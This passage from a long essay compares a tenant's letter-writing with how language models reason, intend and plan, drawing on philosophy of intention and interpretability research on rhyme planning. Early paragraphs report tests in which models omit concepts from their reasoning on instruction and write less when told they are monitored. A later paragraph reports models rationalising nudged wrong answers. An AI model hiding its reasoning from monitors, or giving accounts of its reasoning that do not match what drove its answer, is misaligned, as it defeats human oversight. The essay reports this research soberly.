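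Researchers have run almost exactly this test on models. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) summarises earlier work on two systems of the kind described above, Coconut and CODI. Removing their hidden "thoughts" made little difference to their accuracy, especially on logical reasoning tasks. In Coconut, swapping in the thoughts from a different question also made little difference. The paper's own system did lose accuracy when the researchers blanked out its thoughts. So the answers depend on the hidden steps in some systems and mostly don't in others, and it takes an experiment to find out which.

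GPT-6 Astra's unwritten mathematics probably passes, because it is hard to see how a model could answer a 40-minute problem correctly without any computation about that problem. Fedorenko and colleagues reason similarly about people with brain damage. If a patient can't produce a sentence but can solve an equation correctly, the patient must be thinking without language. The cases differ in that nobody doubted the patient could think, and that the model calculates in a network that learned from language. But someone who accepts correct answers as evidence of wordless thought in patients needs a reason to reject the same evidence in models.

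The tenant had put her threat about the rent into words, saw a reason not to use them, and kept the idea for later in case the landlord refuses. A model's activations from earlier in a conversation can still influence what it writes later in the same conversation, but a new conversation normally starts without them. Some systems also delete the written reasoning between messages, so a model that considered and rejected a threat there would have no record of it. This differs from the tenant's case, but the difference depends on the software around the model, and a developer could change that by saving the reasoning.

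Models are also getting better at leaving things out of their reasoning. In the March 2026 tests, researchers gave more than a dozen models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. OpenAI saw the low rates as good news, since a model that can't steer its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. But Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in OpenAI's later tests, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time in reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

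To follow such an instruction, the model has to leave out the forbidden word but still use the concept to reach an answer. That is quite like what the tenant did, except that somebody told the model what to omit. AISI limits this finding to tests with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use. Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when researchers told it they were monitoring it, which looks more like discretion. But a shorter chain of thought could mean the model was holding something back or just reasoning less. To find out, researchers would have to identify the missing step in the activations and show that it still affected the answer.

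None of this is evidence that a model experiences anything. Hurlburt's students reported thoughts that they were aware of having, and AISI measured only whether answers were correct. Someone might reply that the objection was always about experience, and that the tenant's private thoughts count because she consciously had them. The objection would then have little to do with what the training text leaves out, because it would apply just as well to a model trained on a complete record of everything she thought that evening.

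## The view that writers say what a model of themselves would say

The tenant knows roughly how she writes. She is polite to her landlord, explains too much and hardly ever threatens anyone. According to the self-modelling account, this knowledge helps to produce her letters. She expects to write a certain sentence because it is the sort of thing she would write, and the expectation leads her to write it. If that is right, she writes by prediction too, and we can't object to a language model on the grounds that it does the same.

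The philosopher J. David Velleman has developed the most detailed version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1989 he defined an intention as an expectation that makes itself come true, that someone has because she wants it to come true, and that includes this description of itself. So the tenant intends to ask for a new boiler if she expects to ask for one, expects this because she wants to ask, and understands that the expectation will help make her do so.

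Velleman thinks that such expectations motivate people because they have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, gives the example of Tamsin, who can't decide whether to go to bed or stay up reading. If she expects to stay up, staying up will satisfy her desire to know what she is doing, and this small extra motive may be enough to keep her up. If she had expected to go to bed, the same desire might have led her to do that instead.

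In later work Velleman compares people to actors who improvise the part of themselves. *Responses to Critics* (Velleman 2014) describes someone who is crying uncontrollably and then settles down to have a good cry. At first only grief produces the tears. Then the person realises what they are crying about, sees that crying makes sense, and carries on partly for that reason. Velleman thinks the crying becomes something the person does only at this point. Grief is still the main motive, and the drive to understand oneself can only reinforce or oppose it.

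### The self as a predicted character

Scott Alexander arrived at a similar idea in 2023 by thinking about ChatGPT, which he described as a text predictor that had learned from rewards to play one character, a helpful assistant. He suggested, as speculation, that people develop in much the same way. On his account, a baby's brain begins by predicting what it will sense. Parents then reward some behaviour and punish other behaviour, and the brain learns to play a character who has consistent beliefs, pleases others and thinks well of themselves. After enough years, people forget that they are anything but this character.

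Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, applies the idea to individual remarks. People predict each other well, and even in dreams they produce other characters who talk convincingly. Kind suggests that each of us may be just another person our brain predicts, so that we speak by predicting what we will say and then saying it. As an illustration, Bob invites Alice to play a game that she wins if she correctly predicts what she is about to say. Alice says there is no way to lose, and Bob tells her that she has won.

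Both Kind and Velleman appeal to experiments on cognitive dissonance, in which people who are led to say something they don't believe often come to believe it. Velleman adds that people tend to show emotions that experimenters have led them to attribute to themselves. Kind's explanation is that people treat their own behaviour as evidence of what they are like and then change to fit it, which makes it easier for them to predict themselves.

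The people in these experiments made a mistake like that of the model that opened a box at random and inferred that the prize must be inside. They inferred their beliefs from what they had said, which was poor evidence because the experimenter had got them to say it. Unlike the prize's location, a person's beliefs can change to match the mistaken conclusion. The experiments are good evidence that people's ideas about themselves affect what they do, but they fall well short of showing that every sentence starts as a prediction.

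### Sentences that come true because someone expects them

We can state the structure of Alice's game exactly. Let f(s) be the sentence that someone would write if she expected to write s. The sentence s is stable if

f(s) = s

For Alice, every sentence she can say is stable. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the opposite case, a contrarian who always does something other than what he hears predicted. For him, f(s) never equals s, so no prediction he hears about himself will come true.

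Most writers are somewhere in between. Kind points out that someone of average intelligence can't choose to talk like a genius, or show knowledge of a subject she hasn't learned. If the tenant doesn't know Hungarian, she would end her letter in English even if she somehow expected to end it in Hungarian.

Suppose she is considering three closing lines:

- the polite line, "I look forward to hearing from you."
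- the practical line, "Please let me know when the engineer can come."
- the council line, "If you do not reply by Friday, I will contact the council."

On Velleman's theory, whether each line is stable depends on how much she wants to write it, m, and on the extra push, d, that comes from expecting to write it. A line s is stable if

m(s) + d > m(t) for every other line t

Suppose m is 5 for the polite line and 4 for each of the others, and d is 2. If she expects to write the council line, its total rises to 6, higher than the polite line's 5 and the third line's 4, so she writes it. The same calculation works for the other two lines, so all three are stable. If she hated conflict and m for the council line were only 2, expecting to write it would raise its total only to 4, and she would still write the polite line.

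If m for the polite line were 10, no other line would be stable, and according to the theory she would have nothing to decide. Fernandes notes that Velleman accepts this consequence. It is odd, because people often seem to decide to do things they badly want to do.

A line can also be stable without being a real option. Fernandes imagines Raamy, who is so stubborn that he would swim across a river full of crocodiles if he believed he was going to. He is also so afraid of crocodiles that he can't form that belief. The belief would be self-fulfilling, but he isn't free to decide to swim.

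When several lines are stable and the tenant knows it, she can predict any of them without risk of being wrong. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. In his lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton distinguishes it from the idea that nothing in the present determines the future. Even if the laws of nature already settle that she will write the polite line, had she predicted the council line instead, her prediction would have been correct, because it would have led her to write that line.

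This freedom is a problem for the view that prediction alone produces the sentence. All three predictions would be correct, so a writer who cared only about predicting correctly would have no reason to prefer one of them. We know that Alice will win her game, but we can't tell from the rules what she will say.

### Choosing the least likely line

Perhaps the tenant's past behaviour settles which line she writes. Suppose that six of her last ten letters ended politely, three practically and one with a threat, so her model of herself gives the polite line a probability of 0.6, the practical line 0.3 and the council line 0.1. If she wanted to match these expectations as well as possible, she would write the polite line every time. The loss used to train language models would be −log 0.6, or 0.51, for the polite line, compared with 2.30 for the council line. Each polite ending would also make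 the next one more likely. After one more letter, the polite line would have a probability of 7/11, or 0.64, and over the years her model of herself would come to exaggerate how polite she had been at the start.

But suppose she writes the council line. She may have done so on a whim, in which case the probabilities were accurate and this was the one letter in ten. Or her model of herself may have lacked relevant information. Perhaps her neighbour has just told her that he got a new boiler by contacting the council. If that makes the council line 30 times as likely relative to each of the others, the odds become 0.6 to 0.3 to 3, and its probability is 3/3.9, or about 0.77. A friend who heard the neighbour's story could do this calculation and conclude that she will probably threaten the landlord.

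Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes asking whether one will do something from asking whether to do it. The friend treats the neighbour's success as evidence that the tenant will make the threat, while the tenant can treat it as a reason to make it.

Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, but predicting it doesn't make you get up. If they want you to walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to, and you decide by considering what is good about a walk, not how likely you are to take one. Similarly, the friend could become 99% sure that the tenant will threaten the landlord without anyone having decided anything.

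This doesn't mean the tenant has to ignore her predictions while she makes up her mind. In another of Hieronymi's examples, a trusted friend tells you that you will decide to adopt a child. You believe it, but you haven't decided yet because you don't see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you may become even more confident that your friend was right. Likewise, the tenant could know which line she will choose and still have to choose it.

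She can't, however, use the prediction in place of a decision. She might say, "I always give in, so I suppose I'll be polite", as if she had no say in the matter. Hieronymi, following Jean-Paul Sartre, calls this bad faith, because she will be polite only if she decides to be. But using predictions about oneself is often sensible. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* examines how far people can take their own likely choices as given without disowning them, and concludes that some use of self-prediction in deliberation is legitimate.

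The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that someone who is still deciding can't have probabilities for her own choices. One usually measures a person's probabilities by offering bets, but a friend who offers the tenant £100 if she writes the council line gives her a reason to write it. Fernandes replies that this only makes betting a bad way to measure her probabilities, since she can still judge how likely she is to choose each line. *Levi on causal decision theory* even argues that people couldn't reach a considered decision without beliefs about their own decisions. So the tenant can start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three lines, and deciding on the council line will then make her nearly certain that she will write it.

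### When a language model samples the same line

Suppose a language model gives the three lines the same probabilities, and the software happens to draw the council line, one token at a time. The lines begin with "I", "Please" and "If", so the software first draws "If", which the model gives a probability of only 0.1. Once "If" is in the text, the model gives each of the words that follow a probability close to 1, and the software adds them.

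In Velleman's theory, a firm expectation causes the action. For the word "If", the order is reversed, because the model becomes confident of the council line only after "If" has been drawn. The rest of the line is closer to what Velleman describes, since the model's high probabilities do lead to those words. Kind says that a language model's predictions about itself are automatically correct, but that is true only if the software always picks the most probable token. With sampling, this model's most probable ending fails to appear four times in ten.

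A model that samples the council line when its probability is 0.1 therefore resembles the tenant acting on a whim. A closer match to her decision would be a case where the user mentions the neighbour's success, the model writes out the advantages of a threat in its chain of thought, and the probability of the council line rises to 0.95 before sampling. The reason for the threat would then have affected the choice. But the probability would be 0.95 whether the model was treating the neighbour's success as a reason to threaten or, like the friend, estimating what a tenant who had heard about it would write.

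### Acting out of character

People sometimes do something because it is out of character. Rees (2014), in *Are intelligible agents square?*, argues against Velleman that someone may deliberately act in a way that fits neither her own idea of herself nor anyone else's. For example, the tenant might write the council line because she is tired of being someone who would never write it.

Velleman can reply that being in character includes what someone feels at the moment as well as her lasting traits. The tenant is angry and cold, and it makes sense for an angry, cold person to threaten her landlord. This answers the objection but weakens the theory, because almost anything someone has a motive to do will then count as in character. It also means that the self-model predicts the threat mainly from her anger and her wish for a boiler, which could have produced the threat without the self-model.

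Other critics doubt that people care about making sense to themselves when they act. Hazlett (2009), in a review of *How We Get Along*, Velleman's book on the acting analogy, describes biting into a bagel because he is hungry. Eating the bagel makes sense, but he isn't eating it to do something that makes sense. Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, similarly says that if you asked someone putting butter in her basket whether she was doing it to know what she was doing, she would say no. On Velleman's theory, she would be wrong about her own aim, and so would nearly everyone who intends anything.

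Velleman answers that the drive to understand oneself works largely unconsciously, as it does in the dissonance experiments. Normally, he says, people's characters, behaviour and ideas about themselves fit together so well that the drive doesn't show, and psychologists have to mislead people to reveal it. If so, ordinary action provides little evidence for the theory, because it looks the same whether or not the drive was at work.

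Rees also argues that some people would make less sense to themselves if they became better people. If the tenant has given in to every landlord she has had, giving in again is the most intelligible thing she could do. Velleman does allow for change, since someone who thinks she is brave before she is may act bravely and so become brave. Sometimes this fails, as when the tenant tells herself that she stands up to landlords and fully expects to write the council line, but types the polite one. Velleman regards this as weakness of will, where someone relies on an expectation to fulfil itself and it doesn't.

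Schapiro (2014), in *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, points out that people can predict their own weakness. Schapiro's example is someone who sits down to grade papers and spends the next hour browsing and shopping online. She might well have predicted this and still say, "I don't know what I've been doing!" She lacks a kind of understanding that accurate prediction doesn't provide. If Schapiro is right, a system could predict its own output perfectly and still not understand itself in the way that matters for action.

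### Expecting without evidence

Anscombe observed that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it, and this is a bigger problem for Kind than for Velleman. Kind's predictor works from evidence, including how a person has acted before and how her parents, friends and even fictional characters act. If the tenant worked out her next sentence from such evidence, she would know it only the way her friend does.

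Velleman agrees with Anscombe that people don't base their intentions on sufficient evidence. He thinks they acquire the evidence by forming the intention. Someone who tells a waiter "I'll have the salad" had no proof beforehand that she would have it. But now she expects to, and she knows that such expectations come true, so she has good evidence.

*Practical Reflection* (1992), a review of Velleman's 1989 book of that name, objects that a diner who says "I'll have the salad" both orders the salad and predicts that she will have it, and that the prediction depends on the order. If intentions are similar, each must contain something like an order to oneself as well as a belief about the future, and the order has to come first. The tenant's letter would then be hers because of something like an order she gave herself, rather than because she predicted what she would write.

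Fernandes and Langton also doubt that anyone is entitled to form a belief just because it would come true. Fernandes describes Tamsin's son Carlo, whose mother finds out what he expects from Santa and buys it. Carlo has noticed that Santa always brings what he expects. If he believes he will get a toy bear, he will get one, but before he believes it he has no more evidence for a bear than for any other toy. In *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) reports Langton's puzzle about a box containing a card that has whatever colour you believe it has. It is hard to see how you could come to believe the card is red, since you have no evidence that it is.

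The comparison is not entirely fair to Velleman. Few people care what colour the card is, but the tenant cares how her letter ends, and in Velleman's theory this is why she forms one expectation rather than another. Langton's title refers to a case from William James in which desire also shapes what a person expects. A climber in the Alps can escape only by making a dangerous leap. He has no evidence that he can do it, but hope makes him confident, and confidence steadies his feet.

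Velleman's definition of intention also has to mention desire because some self-fulfilling expectations aren't intentions. Bratman objects that Velleman's theory would give people just as strong a motive to trip over a step or mispronounce a word if they expected to. Holton gives the example of an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep and knows that this belief keeps him awake. He doesn't intend to stay awake, but he might if his belief came from wanting to stay awake.

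Language models have a version of this problem, because their earlier mistakes can make further ones more likely. Even if we count that as the model producing an error because it expects one, the model no more intends the error than the insomniac intends to stay awake.

Fernandes argues that even desire doesn't complete the explanation. Velleman wants epistemic freedom to explain why Tamsin seems free to decide either way, including against her strongest desire. So her desires can't determine which expectation she forms, and the theory seems to assume that she can form whichever she likes. That ability is very close to the ability to decide, which the theory was supposed to explain. This objection may defeat the theory as an account of how deciding feels. The tenant's self-image could still influence her letters, but it would not be what makes her decision count as a choice.

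### What the self-model is built on

Neither habit nor stability explains why the tenant has her particular self-model. Alexander argues that rewards and punishments shaped it. Kind emphasises imitation, in which people learn how to act from their parents, who learned from their own parents. Both accounts could explain why she writes politely, but they explain less about why she wants a boiler.

Kind was responding to *The Void*, a 2025 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist about the character that AI assistants present. When a base model continues a real person's text, it can draw on what the text reveals about the writer, who existed before the text did. But nothing like the assistant existed when developers gave a model a thin description of a helpful, honest and harmless AI, so the model had to fill in the rest, partly from what people had written about AI. nostalgebraist concludes that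 there is very little behind the character.

As Kind summarises the essay, a person's inner states normally cause her actions, and other people infer her character from what she does. Kind replies that people's actions often shape their inner states, as when they adjust their attitudes to fit what they have just done. People also switch characters when they improvise on stage or speak differently to different groups. On this view, humans are "voids too", or at least more like voids than we usually admit.

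Some philosophers would agree. In *The Self as Narrator*, Velleman (2005) describes a rival view that compares a self that creates itself to a rabbit that seems to pull itself out of a hat. The rabbit isn't real, and the hat performs the trick. On this view, the tenant's brain would make up her character, much as a network produces the assistant.

In an online discussion of nostalgebraist's essay, one commenter replied that people get hungry, tired and lonely, so their minds settle on characters that seem likely to get them food, rest and company. The tenant could decide that she doesn't mind cold showers, and cognitive dissonance might help her believe it for a while, but the water would still be cold. Her needs limit which characters she can keep up, and they give her a reason to prefer one closing line to another when all three are stable.

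An assistant's character has limits too, because training gives the network tendencies that don't depend on how the assistant describes itself. If an assistant says it would never reveal a password and then reveals one, its prediction about itself was wrong. But this is a fact about how the assistant behaves. The tenant's cold shower is bad for her whatever she goes on to say or do, while it is much less clear that anything is bad for the assistant if the landlord ignores its letter.

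nostalgebraist doesn't think that the emptiness is inevitable. In the same discussion, the blogger argues that developers chose the thin description and could write a much fuller character instead. If so, that part of the difference comes from how companies have designed their assistants and not from next-token prediction. A fuller description might give the assistant more consistent tastes and principles. It is doubtful whether describing a character as needing something would give the assistant the need, any more than the tenant can stop feeling the cold by describing herself as hardy.

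Velleman's own theory is closer to the commenter's position than to Kind's. Someone having a good cry must feel grief as well as understand it, and a writer likewise needs some motive for the self-model to reinforce.

### A shared way of producing words

If the self-modelling account is true, people intend what they say even though they produce it by prediction. That would refute the argument that language models can't intend what they say because they produce it by prediction. It is harder to conclude from this that models do intend what they say.

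Kind suggests ordering a coffee in the words someone else would use, and asks who is then speaking. Suppose a tenant orders the way her landlord would, with a curt "Flat white, and hurry up." She predicts his words and says them, but she is the one who wants the coffee. Later she imitates him for a friend, saying, "You're not getting a new boiler." On Kind's account, the landlord would produce this sentence the same way, by predicting what he would say and saying it, but he would be refusing her a boiler, whereas she is making fun of him.

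The two people produce the same words in the same way, but their intentions differ because they want different things from the sentence. So even if a language model and the tenant both wrote by predicting what a certain character would say, they might not share an intention. Velleman's definition also requires that the writer expect the sentence because she wants that expectation to come true, and a model would have to meet this condition too. Kind's version has no such condition, so it applies easily to language models, but just as easily to the tenant's impression of her landlord.

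## Whether language models plan what they will say

The tenant had decided to ask for a new boiler before she typed "and I". According to a common argument, a language model can't have such a prior intention because it produces one token at a time. On this view, when the software adds "would", nothing has yet settled whether the letter will ask for a replacement or a repair.

People also produce words one at a time, but they often have later words ready. The speaker who said that Seymour "sliced the knife with a salami," instead of "sliced the salami with a knife," already had "knife" in mind when it was time to say "salami." So the order in which a speaker or a network produces words doesn't show when each word was chosen.

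The argument may appeal to people partly because of the mistaken idea that a model starts afresh with every token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the network computes activations at each position in the text, and attention makes them available to later positions. What the network computed at "and I" can therefore influence the word it produces five tokens later. Even if the software discarded those activations, the network would recompute them from the same text. Only experiments can show whether the activations contain anything like a plan, and the answer depends on what counts as one.

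### Three ways of looking ahead

Activations sometimes contain information about later words simply because those words are easy to predict. After "I look forward to hearing", for instance, they will probably contain information about "from you". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could probably read many of its future outputs from its activations, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan.

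A network can also compute something at one token because the result will be useful at a later one. Similarly, the tenant might look up the dates of the breakdowns before she starts writing. This is preparation, but she could do it before deciding what to ask for.

A network might also represent a particular word or idea that it is going to write, and produce earlier words that lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen call this "planning" only if the representation causes both the later word and earlier words that make room for it. Only this kind of looking ahead resembles a prior intention, because the tenant's decision to ask for a replacement shaped the whole sentence and not just the word "replace".

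### Information about later words

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the question, used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the numbers set during training). From the model's activations at a single token, the researchers could predict later tokens in its output with more than 48% accuracy at some layers.

In ordinary text, a model's activations carry information about upcoming words only a short distance ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of three larger models. The classifiers predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from overall word frequencies would. How far ahead the information extends also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that activations mostly carry information about the next few tokens when a model produces strings from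 an artificial grammar, but that the information extends further ahead when the model has to find a path.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to predict features of a model's answer from its activations before it had produced the first token. They predicted the length of the answer, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal that would appear in a story and the option the model would eventually choose in a multiple-choice question. The predictions were well above chance. For the story animals, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. When the researchers asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, base models were very inaccurate and most assistants only slightly better, so the classifiers were using information that the models couldn't report.

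Some of this may be unsurprising, since anyone who reads a request for a detailed essay can predict a long answer without having planned one. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. They took two prompts that led to different animals and replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from the other. If these activations determined the animal, the story should have switched to the other prompt's animal. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and usually the animal didn't change.

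The network could still attend to the rest of the prompt, so the choice may have depended on activations that the researchers did not alter. But the stories show little sign of planning. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but that description fits many other animals, so it is little evidence that the fox was chosen in advance. *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that a classifier in such experiments may find information about possible continuations because the network computed where they lead, because it represents facts about the situation from which they follow, or because the classifier itself learned to reconstruct them.

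### Preparing for later words

Training for next-token prediction can reward preparation by adjusting what the network computes at one token to improve its predictions at later ones. This is possible because later predictions depend partly on earlier activations, and the training program lowers the total loss, even though it scores each prediction separately.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much it matters that later losses shape the computation at earlier tokens. They did this by training models with that influence blocked, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but these contain only information that was useful for the prediction being made at the time. They call this information breadcrumbs.

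The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. A network sees a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but occasionally has to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. With ordinary training, the network learned to apply the function to each number as it arrived, even when it needed the sum only one time in a hundred. Its loss in that case was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic network and 1.26 for one that always answered zero.

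With ordinary English, the difference was much smaller. They trained GPT-2 both ways and compared the average loss:

myopic loss − ordinary loss = 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12

This corresponds to an increase in perplexity from about 27 to 30. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, or a perplexity of about 206. So GPT-2 gained a great deal from using earlier text but little from preparing for later text. Preparation mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

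Rofin and colleagues point out another way that apparently useless information can arise. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature of the text is useful at some positions, the network may compute it at others too. So finding a feature before the model needs it is not enough to show that training put it there as preparation.

### Writing towards a rhyme

The boiler letter would be a poor test of whether a model has a goal in mind, because "would like you to" can be followed by "repair" as easily as by "replace". Rhyme is a better test, because a poet who waits until the end of a line to choose its last word may find no word that both rhymes and makes sense.

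In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to describe Claude's activations in terms of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and pick the rhyme at the end.

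When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line tended to end in "habit", and the earlier words changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the feature for the rhyming sound instead made the line end in "jaguar". The researchers could also trace part of how the "rabbit" features affected earlier words. These features activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable.

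The researchers also injected words that the model had not been considering. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, Claude had originally written about a "peaceful night". When they added a feature for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, injecting "green" or "rabbit" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, they tried steering at each token in turn, and only steering at the line break had any effect.

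The lines ending in "green" are harder to explain without planning than those ending in "night". Claude could have written the "night" lines without aiming at "night", by learning which words tend to appear in the second line of a couplet when the first ends in "light". But poets seldom rhyme "light" with "green", so this pattern is less likely to explain the "green" lines. Claude had to write a line that led to "green" even though the couplet gave it no reason to use that word.

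Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a newer tool that translates activations into sentences, and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 also planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". This extends the finding to a much more capable model, but a description of the activations doesn't by itself show that the plan shaped the line.

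### Where models improvise

Researchers outside Anthropic can't examine Claude's activations, so they have looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers found no sign that it had planned "habit", and suggested that cues from the sound and topic combined late in the line to produce the word.

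The best evidence of planning in public models covers shorter distances. Choosing between "a" and "an" requires knowing the next word, so Hanna and Ameisen had models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" more than 80% of the time when it was needed. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. In a similar task, models had to give the answer to a subtraction problem in a sentence, using "is" before 1 and "are" before other numbers. Small models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, so they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

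The same family of models planned much less in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line, but the new second lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones did. The model seemed to start the second line without much of a plan, then detect that the end was near and retrieve the sound it needed from the first line.

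Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme, they calculated the average difference between a model's activations on first lines with one rhyme and on first lines with another, then added that difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

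Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the final word, and asked each model to complete the remaining text. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words did help to make that rhyme more likely. Steering the models towards a different noun also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 of them. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal.

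The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when they measured how much the earlier words helped, which could have hidden a small effect. They also found a few features that set up short phrases, such as "in the night". A model that plans only the last few words of a line could pass Maar and colleagues' test without having chosen an ending at the start.

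It also matters where researchers intervene. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line is similar to changing the word itself, so even a model that doesn't plan would then produce a different rhyme. The line break is more informative because it has no sound to rhyme with. Ma and Rui found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. But when they replaced these activations with those from a poem with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, up to 63% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from Meta, still based its rhyme on the last word of the first line.

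Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a version of Anthropic's experiment on four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break had a strong effect, but a different one from the effect on Claude, where the injected word "green" had appeared at the end of the line. In one set of tests with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme did not change. A typical result, with "around" injected, was "Around the beach he soon found out."

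Jacopin also replaced all of Gemma's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines then took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. This rules out the kind of plan at the line break that Anthropic described, at least in Gemma, but the model could still plan from the last word of the previous line. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on how far the Claude finding extends, not as a refutation of it.

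Some models plan a word or a short phrase ahead, and at least one plans a whole line, but text that reads as if it were planned doesn't show that a model planned it. Larger models seem more likely to plan, though size alone doesn't seem to be enough. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning, because if a model fails to predict "an", the training program supplies it anyway. A model that learns from text it generated has to continue from the "a" it produced instead. This could be why Maar and colleagues found more planning after post-training, although they didn't test that explanation.

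### What the rabbit lacks

The plan to end with "rabbit" meets some of Bratman's requirements for an intention. It exists before the action and leads the model to find means to an end, as when it chooses "like" to set up a comparison with a rabbit. But "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. A tenant can consider asking for a replacement or a repair, but she can't consistently intend to ask for both. The two words likewise look more like options the model was still considering at that point. It may have settled on "rabbit" only when it began the comparison.

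It is also doubtful that such plans resist reconsideration well. Someone writing a couplet who needs a rhyme for "light" and thinks of "green" will normally reject it. When "green" was injected into Claude, it usually wrote towards that word, even though doing so broke the rhyme. The plan for the line was therefore poorly coordinated with the plan for the poem. However, the injection failed in 30% of cases, and the comparison is a little unfair because no equivalent injection has been tried on a human poet.

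Hanna and Ameisen gave models the wrong article and checked whether the intended noun still followed. The best models wrote something like "a accountant" 30% to 40% of the time, so they sometimes kept the planned noun even when the article didn't fit it. The larger models were more likely to abandon the planned word when it was a number. If there were five dogs, two went away, and the researchers supplied "Now there is", these models tended to continue with "1", which is grammatical but wrong. A person who had said "is" by mistake would more likely say "sorry, are" and carry on to "three".

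In the rhyme experiments, the model's representation of "rabbit" matters for one line, while the tenant's plan to get a new boiler lasts through a night's sleep, an unrelated phone call and several letters. Her plan also constrains her other plans, since she can't arrange to be away on the day the engineer comes. The experiments don't test whether a model's activations could support a plan of that kind, and a new conversation normally starts without the activations from the previous one.

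### Plans that a model writes down

An assistant working on a long task can keep its plan in a file. If the tenant asks it to get the boiler replaced, it might write down that it will send a letter today, contact the council if the landlord hasn't replied by Friday, and keep Tuesday free for an engineer. In a new conversation on Friday, it opens the file, finds no reply from the landlord, and writes to the council.

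This plan persists, and it can be partial in the way Bratman describes, since the assistant can leave the wording of the second letter until later. The assistant can also check the plan against the tenant's calendar. If what matters is a plan's role in guiding later conduct, keeping it in a file does not seem to disqualify it, since people rely on diaries too.

But a file can persist without anyone being committed to it. If someone changed "boiler" to "roof" overnight, the tenant would know that this had never been her plan. An assistant with no other record might start looking for roofers. If it also had the original request or the first letter, it could notice that the roof didn't fit. In the experiment with moves on a grid, however, models often changed their choice because of a sentence that researchers had added to their reasoning, which suggests that we can't assume an assistant would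 reject the altered plan.

The written plan may also differ from whatever is guiding the model. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote out reasoning that justified it. The answer apparently came first and shaped several sentences of argument, much as "rabbit" shaped a line. This is evidence that models look further ahead than a couplet requires, but it also means that a list of sensible steps could merely rationalise what the model was going to do anyway.

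Researchers could test whether a written plan works as an intention by changing one step and seeing whether the assistant's actions change. They could then add a step that conflicts with the rest of the plan, such as cancelling the engineer, and see whether the assistant questions it. An assistant would be treating the plan as a series of orders if it obeyed every edit, and acting on something other than the plan if it ignored them all.

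## How people and models tell words they meant from words they did not

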